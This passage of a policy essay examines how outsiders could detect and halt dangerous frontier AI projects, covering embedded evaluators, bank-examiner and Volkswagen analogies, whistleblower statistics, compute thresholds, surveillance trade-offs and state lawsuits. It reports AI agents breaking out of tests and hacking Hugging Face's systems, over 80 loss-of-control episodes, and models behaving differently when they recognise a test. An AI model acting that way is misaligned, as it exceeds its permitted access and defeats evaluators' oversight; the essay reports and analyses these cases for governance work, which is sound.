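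Transluce's agreement has a more serious restriction. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that exists only inside OpenAI, but cannot publish any results about internal-only models. An intelligence explosion would probably involve such a model. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will read them, though not a regulator.

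METR's part looks stronger because it will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within it. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the work will be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

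OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Mowshowitz is glad that the company voluntarily let in credible evaluators, but he says it has not met Altman's commitment, and he is right based on the published terms.

A state can get further because it can compel a company to hand over information. California, which had already subpoenaed OpenAI, sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the Attorney General's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested the claim yet. Unlike METR, the Attorney General does not have to worry about losing access if he criticises a company.

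### Resident examiners in banks

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. American regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. These examiners have much stronger powers than METR has, because a bank generally must show them what they ask for and cannot edit their findings. The regulators collect fees from the banks by law and keep most of what they learn confidential. Bank examiners have still missed or tolerated some very large failures.

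In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase. Traders in the bank's London office nevertheless lost $6.2 billion on complex bets. Their unit had exceeded its own risk limits more than 300 times in four months. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had left important data out of its reports to the examiners, and that the examiners pressed for answers only after journalists wrote about the trades.

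The six METR staff at Anthropic face a similar difficulty, with fewer people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier lab, because just reading its internal documents would take most of their time. He is probably right about a full audit, but more people might not be enough. JPMorgan had ten times as many examiners, and they missed the trades because they were looking at other parts of the bank and relied on what it sent them.

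At Wells Fargo, examiners knew in early 2010 of about 700 internal complaints that staff were gaming their sales targets, but the regulator's own review in 2017 found no evidence that the examiners had followed up on them. Employees kept opening accounts without customers' permission, and the first large fines came only in September 2016. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve later admitted that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. In both cases, people with the authority to act received the warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff did when they responded to the June alert before the Hugging Face attack.

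Companies can also seek a more lenient regulator. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it regulated and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide had to sell itself to Bank of America the following year, and Congress later abolished the agency. AI developers now choose their own evaluators, and METR has acknowledged that objecting to redactions could affect its future access to companies. A regulator could remove much of the pressure on evaluators to please developers by assigning them to companies, rotating them and charging the companies a compulsory fee to pay for the evaluations.

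### What a test on the road revealed about Volkswagen

Inspectors with full access can still be misled if they rely on a test the company knows how to pass. Volkswagen's software could recognise the official emissions test because each car ran on laboratory rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and turned them down in ordinary driving.

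In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on the road. The engineers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them through cities, along motorways and over hills. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the laboratory test. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit, which made a fault in the instruments unlikely. The group had expected to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones, and was not looking for fraud.

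The university's equipment was less precise than a laboratory's, but Volkswagen could not control when or where the engineers used it. AI evaluators have another reason to want measurements that the developer does not control, because models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, even if their developer never intended them to. Apollo lists this as a weakness of testing finished models. Evaluators could examine random samples of a model's real work inside the company, or check that the model they received is the one the company's own staff use. They could also compare the company's account of its computation with independent readings from its data centres.

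The engineers published their independent measurements in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit the cheating until September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next year's models. In the meantime, it blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. A 16-month delay like this would be far too long for an AI project that takes weeks.

### AI systems as inspectors

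A whole-lab inspection would produce far more text than people could read. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had this problem. Mother Jones reports that they spent only six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". AI Frontiers' proposal also relies on AI agents to search company data and pass possible violations to people.

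Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, has suggested using AI inspectors to solve the secrecy problem as well. An AI system could read everything in a company or a rival state's laboratory and report only violations. Both parties would first examine the inspector and how it was trained. They would then run it on isolated machines and, when it finished, erase its memory of any valuable ideas it had seen, which they couldn't do with a human inspector.

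Such an inspector could leak very little if the isolation held. If it could send out only one bit a day, meaning "violation" or "no violation", it would send 365 bits a year, which is less than the information in a short sentence of ordinary text. Sending out a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 22 billion years.

Trusting the inspector's answer is harder, because whoever trained it might have taught it to overlook some violations, and a company could plant text in its own files to mislead it. Using the company's own agents, an option AI Frontiers mentions, would make this worse. The parties could test the inspector by hiding made-up violations among the real records, without telling its makers, and counting how many it found. If it found 95 out of 100, they would have some reason to trust it with ordinary violations, but much less reason to trust it with violations disguised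 in ways nobody had thought to test. The word "violation" alone would also not persuade a court, so an alarm would have to give human inspectors the right to open the records behind it.

### Employees as a source

Employees already have the access that outsiders must negotiate for. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, while auditors exposed 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) exposed 7%. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed more than the SEC, but no single group exposed most of the frauds.

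In 82% of the cases where employees gave their names, they said that after reporting they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

The same three economists later estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the books closely. More frauds then came to light at those companies than at others. The economists used the difference to estimate that only about a third of frauds at large companies are detected in normal times. The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and accounting fraud is a different offence from training a forbidden model. Still, the estimate gives reason to doubt that a secret shared by many employees will always come out.

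California's SB 53 gives its strongest protection to the small group of employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It forbids contracts that would stop them from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. An engineer who trains models might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer when reporting a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but not necessarily when reporting a dangerous project that breaks no law. The state has no law against an intelligence explosion as such, so an engineer who reported a project likely to cause one might not be protected.

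The EU's whistleblower directive covers a wider group, including contractors, former employees and job applicants, and it has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They can report to the authorities without telling the company first. But the authorities normally have up to three months to tell the person what they have done about the report, roughly three times as long as the 29-day run. It is also doubtful how much the directive would help someone employed in San Francisco.

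Companies can discourage reporting in ways that never reach a court. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the terms and released former employees from them. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had also required staff to give up federal whistleblower rewards and to ask permission before speaking to regulators.

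Employees' contact with outside evaluators has led to a dispute at OpenAI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with the evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from interviewing employees, whatever the reason for the firings.

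A secure channel can reduce that fear. SB 53 requires internal anonymous channels, which are useful when managers do not know about a problem, but if the managers were responsible, a report would alert them. Since November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office has run an encrypted tool that lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Employees would have to use it away from work because, according to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Anonymity also gives little protection if only five people knew the secret.

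Rewards can compensate people for some of the risk. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and has paid out more than $2 billion since the programme began. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where informants can claim part of what the government recovers from fraud against it, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

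The SEC's formula would work badly with the American AI laws because their penalties are low. California's maximum of $1 million for one violation would not exceed the SEC's minimum, so it would produce no reward. A repeat violation in New York or Illinois would earn a whistleblower between $300,000 and $900,000, probably less than many senior researchers would lose in salary and shares. The maximum European fine in the earlier example, $1.4 billion, would produce a reward of at least $140 million. An American legislature that wanted researchers to come forward would therefore do better to promise a fixed sum, whatever the fine. It would also have to pay for reports that prevent a violation, since such reports may not lead to a fine.

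### How soon the first report would arrive

A simple calculation shows how much the willingness to report matters. Suppose 500 employees know about a forbidden project and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a year. If they decide independently and are equally likely to report on any day, the authorities can expect 500 × 0.005 = 2.5 reports a year. The first one arrives after 146 days on average. The general formulas, for *N* employees who each report at a yearly rate *q*, are

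average wait in days = 365 ÷ (N × q)

chance of a report within t days = 1 − e^(−N × q × t ÷ 365)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The table also includes the 18-day deadline from the earlier example.

| Informed employees (illustration) | Yearly chance that each reports | Average wait for first report | Chance within 18 days | Chance within 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5% | 146 days | 12% | 18% |
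| 500 | 5% | 15 days | 71% | 86% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4 years | 1% | 2% |
| 50 | 5% | 146 days | 12% | 18% |

Protection and rewards would have to increase reporting tenfold to move from the first row to the second. The health-care figures suggest that a roughly threefold increase is more realistic, although they compare shares of frauds rather than individual employees. If the rate tripled from 0.5% to 1.5%, the first report from 500 employees would take 49 days on average, with a 45% chance of arriving within 29 days.

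Employees do not decide independently either, because they have the same managers, hear about the same dismissals and may all own shares in the company. If there is a 50% chance that everyone is too afraid to speak up, the 86% in the second row falls to 43%. A well-publicised case in which a whistleblower kept her job and received a reward would instead encourage all of them at once.

The number of informed employees matters as much as their willingness to report. Restricting a project to 50 people would cancel the whole benefit of a tenfold rise in reporting (last row). Such secrecy has been difficult until now because frontier research needs many people who talk to each other. It becomes easier as AI systems take over more of the work, so employees may become a less reliable source of information just as an intelligence explosion begins.

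## Monitoring small projects, and what it would cost in liberty

Whistleblowers, chip counts and satellites are least useful against small projects, which have few people and few chips. For now, such projects are not much of a threat, because a hundred chips would need 79 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. But they could become one if training a dangerous model came to require less computation than it does today.

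### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so training an equally capable model takes less and less computation. This trend, usually called algorithmic progress, means that a fixed compute threshold covers a smaller share of dangerous models each year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both near the frontier in 2025, took only about 4 or 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is at most one-twentieth of the threshold in the American state laws.

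Estimates of the speed of this progress differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and leaves out reinforcement learning.

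Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability and estimated a sixfold gain. The result depends on how much a model improves with extra computation, which they could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models. Their range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The fastest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. MIRI's researcher tracked the least computation any model had needed to reach each of several levels of ability. The median gain across levels was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was about sixtyfold. Gains at individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so the average deserves little weight. The researcher expected a twentyfold gain a year,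 with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic who called the method unreliable still predicted about a thirteenfold gain over the following year.

If the computation needed falls by a factor *r* each year, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP will need only 10^24 after

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(r)

The lower figure is the limit in the draft superintelligence treaty. The last column of the table shows how long it would be before sixteen chips, the most the treaty would allow outside a monitored site, could train an equally capable model in a year.

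| Yearly gain | Source | Range given | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 1.8× to 5.3× | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 1× to 50× | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2× to 200× | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 2× to 200× | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

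Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, which would make the first of these times two years. Its author admits that the guess might change from day to day. Nobody should plan around a single row of the table, but even at the slowest rate, a threshold would be a hundred times too high in about four years.

### Copying a capability and reaching it first

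The two fastest rates measure catching up, which is easier than reaching a capability first. A follower already knows that the thing can be done and may have read how. It can also train its model on the first model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original model's ability using about 3% of the training computation. The sixteenfold and sixtyfold rates are therefore evidence of how soon a small group could reproduce a dangerous model after someone else built one, but not of how soon it could build the first.

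Small projects may also gain less from new methods than large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. If most progress depends on scale in this way, someone with sixteen chips benefits much less from it than the table assumes. But these runs were tiny, so applying the result to frontier training runs means extrapolating over many orders of magnitude.

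*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the general argument that large developers will reach dangerous capabilities first. As training gets cheaper, more people can reach a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and everyone can achieve more with the same budget (the "performance effect"). A company with a thousand times the budget benefits too, so it stays ahead as older capabilities spread to others. Pilz and his co-authors conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

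This is a good argument for starting with the biggest companies, and it fits current disclosure laws well. It is weaker under a ban. If every law-abiding company stops at 10^24 FLOP while training methods keep improving, they lose their lead, and a group that ignores the limit could eventually be first.

Open-weight models shorten the time gained by overseeing large developers. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October. The newsletter Interconnects cautions that such comparisons use simple standard set-ups rather than the tools the models were trained with. The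 LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the four-month average nearly eight months.

Even eight months is shorter than any time in the table, and a group that downloads a finished model skips the training run. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The leading open models take up about one terabyte each, small enough to fit on a portable drive. But the lag depends on what well-funded companies choose to publish, and a government can forbid companies in its territory to publish a dangerous model. An American ban alone would not be enough, because the top open-weight model in Epoch AI's cyber comparison comes from the Chinese company Z.ai.

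### What governments could do once small groups are enough

A lower threshold would cover more small projects. The draft treaty already has a second limit, at 10^22 FLOP, above which a developer would need approval and monitoring. At the rent assumed earlier, $2 an hour for each chip, a run of that size costs about $14,000, compared with $139 million for 10^26 FLOP. A legislature that chose the lower limit would be regulating university departments and hobbyists who could afford such a run, most of whom would have nothing to hide.

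Barnett proposes limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and having them rent computation from large cloud providers, whose data centres are easy to monitor. This is one of the milder options, since a biologist could still train a model and only the provider would need to be checked. But she would no longer have a machine that nobody else could inspect or switch off, and the rule would not affect chips that small buyers already own. Barnett also mentions a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters, to make it harder to split one large run among many small sites.

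A government could instead slow the erosion by restricting the publication of efficient training methods. If this cut the yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to threefold, the compute needed for a given capability would take 4.2 years to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 operations, instead of 2.6. Barnett thinks some limits on research are necessary if restraint is to last more than a few months, and suggests regular interviews with researchers to check compliance. He argues that few people can advance the frontier, so a secret programme that recruited several of them would leave noticeable gaps elsewhere. The interviews would fail if researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate, or if AI systems took over their work. McGinnis's worry that sincere scientists can't predict which results will matter also applies to research limits.

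All these measures work only if dangerous projects need either scarce hardware or people with rare skills. Barnett accepts that if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing computation would probably become infeasible. A government that still wanted to prevent such training would have to monitor the general population.

### Three views of mass surveillance

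Nick Bostrom considers that situation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity has not drawn one so far. Atomic bombs might have been one, but they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the same energy by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless states become much better at preventive policing and global governance.

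Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" as an extreme form of such policing. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers look at whatever seems suspicious. The safeguards include blurring intimate images and having both software and people monitor the officers. He offers it as a thought experiment rather than a plan, and recognises that it could help a despot stay in power. The hypothesis gives a reason to want strong policing if a small group could devastate civilisation, but it does not establish that AI will give a small group that power.

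Sotala and Yampolskiy were more doubtful in their survey. They considered large-scale surveillance ethically problematic and expected major political resistance, especially if AI risk were its only justification. They also thought the need for it depended on how easily someone could develop AGI in secret, which is a sensible test of necessity. As long as frontier training takes thousands of chips, a government can look for the chips and leave everyone else alone. The test gives people less protection from surveillance as this barrier to secret development continues to erode.

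David Wood is the most willing to build such a system. In Transpolitica's *Trustable monitoring*, he quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's half-joking law that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Wood wants to detect reckless developers as well as malicious ones, and compares them to drunk drivers, who cannot refuse a breath test on grounds of privacy. His safeguards rely on a separation of powers. One agency would watch for dangerous projects, a separate body would watch that agency, elected politicians would supervise both, and courts and journalists could challenge all of them. Senior staff would have to follow principles that both main parties support.

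The breath test is a poor comparison for mass monitoring. Wood's police officer tests a driver after seeing the car swerve, but the monitoring Wood has in mind would have to look at people who had given no cause for suspicion. Wood himself also notes that an agency hunting for secret projects has to conceal some of its methods, whereas patients know what their doctors may read. The public can't easily check a promise about methods it isn't allowed to know.

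### Abuse, false accusation and caution

Wood's model for this oversight is MI5, the British domestic intelligence agency, which answers to an independent commissioner and a committee of Parliament. In January 2023, a British tribunal ruled that MI5 had unlawfully held people's data between 2014 and 2019 because it lacked proper safeguards for storing and deleting the data. The case shows that a court can hold a secret agency to account, but the commissioner's office learned of the full problem only when MI5 reported it in 2019, more than four years after the violations began.

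Mass surveillance can also achieve less than hoped. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the American government was collecting records of most domestic telephone calls. An official oversight board later reviewed the programme and could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Telephone records reveal little about what someone is building, so a search for AI projects that used other data might do better. But a secret court had repeatedly approved the telephone programme, which is a reason not to take an agency's word that it needs the data.

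Surveillance is harder to confine to dangerous uses with AI chips than with uranium. A state can control uranium without watching the people who use electricity from nuclear plants. But the chips that could train a forbidden model are also used for medical research, filmmaking and answering private questions, so a monitor that inspects what they are running may see all of this. An official with access to that information could use it against a rival party or a newspaper. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule.

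A search for secret projects can harm research even when the government acts in good faith. In 2018, the US Justice Department began its China Initiative to find economic espionage, and later extended it to academics accused of hiding connections to China. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent and found that 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with stronger feelings may have been more likely to respond. Even so, a similar fear among AI researchers would drive away some of the people a regulator most needs, including those who work on safety.

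Political opposition may prevent such a system from being built. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and the public to resist it as people come to depend on the companies' products. Small developers would have more reason to object than large ones, because they would lose privacy because of a danger that the large companies had created.

### Finding a few guilty projects among many innocent ones

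Even an accurate search would mostly flag innocent projects, because forbidden ones would be rare. Suppose there are *g* forbidden projects and *i* innocent ones, and the search flags each forbidden project with probability *s* and each innocent one with probability *f*. The share of flagged projects that are forbidden is

(g × s) ÷ (g × s + i × f)

Suppose ten of 100,000 small AI projects are forbidden, and a search catches 99% of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. That would be very good for a real instrument, but it would flag about ten forbidden projects and 1,000 innocent ones, so about 99 in 100 accusations would be wrong.

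If two inspectors spend a week on each flagged project, the work takes about 2,020 inspector-weeks. To finish within 18 days, the deadline in the earlier example, the regulator would need nearly 800 inspectors, almost three times as many as the IAEA employed in 2021.

Searching for people works far worse than searching for projects. Suppose the government monitors 30 million programmers to find the 50 who work on those ten projects.

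| Illustration: 99% detection, 1% false alarms | Small AI projects | Programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Number searched | 100,000 | 30 million |
| Guilty | 10 | 50 |
| Guilty and flagged | About 10 | About 50 |
| Innocent and flagged | About 1,000 | About 300,000 |
| Innocent for each guilty one flagged | 101 | About 6,000 |

### How supporters of monitoring reply

Checking in stages could reduce the false alarms. If a second, independent test caught 90% of the forbidden projects and wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent ones, about nine forbidden and ten innocent projects would remain. Inspectors could reasonably visit all nineteen. But the tests might not be independent, since a start-up that hides its work from competitors could look suspicious in both. The first stage should therefore use records that reveal little, such as chip purchases, and an official should need a judge's permission before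 reading anyone's messages or code.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre denies that limits on computation require invasive surveillance. In *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, he proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP, enforced partly through security features in the chips, and says that checking it would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. He is right about a cap at that level, but he acknowledges that better algorithms might require a lower one. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the cap would have to fall to 10^24 FLOP in less than four years to cover the same capability. On the earlier assumptions, a run of that size costs about $1.4 million, which thousands of companies could afford.

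Scher, Abecassis and colleagues answer the fear of despotism by saying that their treaty carries less authoritarian risk than the present course, on which governments or companies could use advanced AI for their own surveillance and propaganda. This may be true, but it compares two futures that nobody has observed. The argument also supports narrow chip controls much better than it supports requiring everyone to wear a camera.

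Barnett's more practical reply is that governments should track chips and limit their spread now, while the burden is still fairly small, because chips are hard to recover once they have spread and a published model is nearly impossible to recall. On this view, early controls on a few large companies are partly a way to avoid mass surveillance later. They would also delay the arrival of a dangerous model that small groups could copy. But the controls would have to begin before anyone could show that they were necessary, and a government might keep them long after they had stopped working.

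Pilz and his co-authors would also use the remaining time to prepare defences. A large developer that finds a dangerous capability first could warn the government and help repair the software that a weaker copy might attack. These defences don't require anyone to monitor hobbyists. They are more promising against hacking than against biological weapons, where Pilz's team expects the attacker to have a large advantage. If open-weight developers kept publishing at their present pace, defenders would have about six or seven months to finish the repairs.

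## Stopping a project once a violation is found

A missing batch of chips, an odd power reading or an engineer's report gives officials a reason to suspect a project, but somebody still has to stop it. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the tests continue.

Officials first have to confirm the warning, usually from the developer's own records, and make sure nobody deletes those records. Then someone with authority has to order a halt and enforce it. The developer should get a hearing before the halt or soon afterwards. Finally, the authorities decide whether the work may resume and whether the company should pay a penalty. The table shows who could do each step in late 2026.

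| Step | California | New York | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the warning | Attorney General can subpoena records | Attorney General can subpoena records | Commission can demand documents and test the model itself | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony |
| Preserve evidence | A judge can order it | A judge can order it | Commission can fine a provider for false or missing answers | Destroying records to obstruct an investigation is a crime |
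| Order a halt | A judge, if the Attorney General asks | A judge, if the Attorney General asks | Commission can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A judge, if the FTC asks |
| Enforce the order | Contempt of court | Contempt of court | Fines | Contempt of court |
| Hear the developer | In court | In court | Before the Commission, then in the EU's courts | In court |
| Decide on release or penalty | The judge | The judge | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts | Usually the judge |

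An American official who believes a training run is dangerous can stop it only by persuading a judge that the developer is breaking an existing law. California's SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties but gives nobody the power to shut a model down. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and its duties don't begin until January 2027. An older New York statute lets the state's Attorney General ask a court, on five days' notice, to stop a business that persistently breaks the law, but dangerous research may be legal.

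The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2026 it has been able to require changes to a general-purpose model or take it off the market, and a panel of independent scientists can prompt it to act by sending an alert. But its orders concern the European market, so a developer could withdraw the model from Europe and keep using it for research in San Francisco.

The federal government looks less likely to act quickly. The FTC is investigating the whole industry, but such inquiries can take years (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). President Trump has also tried to restrain the states by ordering the creation of a task force to challenge their AI laws in court (Los Angeles Times, 2025, *Trump signs order to limit state AI regulations*). A state that gave itself the power to halt a model might have to defend that power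 against both the federal government and the developer.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's action over the Hugging Face attack is the best test so far of how quickly a state can respond. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report, Bonta had signed a binding agreement with OpenAI the year before, when he cleared its restructuring. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

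| Action | Date in 2026 | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama announces a subpoena | 24 August | 44 |
| California opens a formal investigation | By 6 September | At most 57 |
| California serves a subpoena | About 30 September | About 81 |
| California sues | 16 November | 128 |

Bonta makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. On this claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs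 the testing's social value.

Neither claim, as IBTimes UK describes them, rests on SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risk. Bonta could perhaps present a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice, but the law fits this incident badly. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high bar for reportable incidents. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began inside a test. SB 53 therefore seems to have contributed little to the lawsuit, which Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

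California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Warnings in OpenAI's technical report, which go back to late May, support his claim. A court could still find that the attack was foreseeable but not a public nuisance.

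Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 episodes once against each of the two named defendants, but could be far higher if it counted every misleading statement separately. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, largely because the company had made so many misleading statements about its pelvic mesh implants.

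An order to change how OpenAI works would matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants to force the company to install monitoring systems and secure testing environments. But such an order could come late. Local governments in California sued lead paint makers in 2000, won on public nuisance grounds, and settled only in 2019.

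The dispute over the subpoenas shows how hard it is to confirm a warning. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing CyberScoop, quotes the complaint as describing OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and some censored correspondence that gave few details of the incidents. OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow that it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true, since a company can brief officials many times without handing over its logs. If the complaint is accurate, the subpoena had produced very little by the time the lawsuit was filed 47 days later.

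OpenAI's broader defence is that the state has singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. In a statement reported in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, and promised to keep engaging with Bonta's office. Other companies' agents have also broken out of tests, which may help OpenAI argue that its conduct was normal for the industry, though that does little for the public if the whole industry's tests are unsafe. No court has ruled on the claims.

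A 29-day training run that began on the day of the attack would have finished on 9 August, about four weeks before news of the formal investigation. By the time Bonta sued, the developer could have completed four such runs and started a fifth. Even measured from OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, the state's decision to sue took 118 days, four times as long as the run, and no improvement in detection could make up for that delay.

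This comparison is somewhat unfair to California, because the attack was already over and Bonta was building a case about past conduct. His office can move much faster when the facts are clear. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill X1-1 Annual Report 2026* (2026) describes a dispute over federal funding in which the department sued on 8 January, obtained a temporary restraining order the next day and had an injunction the following month. But a state knows when money has not arrived, and to get an order against an AI developer as quickly, it would need equally clear evidence of what was happening inside the company.

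Fifteen states, including Iowa and Pennsylvania, demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. If a project is still running, halting it could destroy evidence, because chips lose what is in their memory when the power goes off. An order to stop should therefore require the developer to save the model and its logs first and to file a sealed copy with the court. This would also reduce the harm from a mistaken order, since an innocent developer could resume from the saved version.

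### Orders that take effect before a full hearing

Florida has asked for something closer to an emergency halt. On 28 September its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction that would bind OpenAI while his main lawsuit continued. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the order would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent guardrails and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida.

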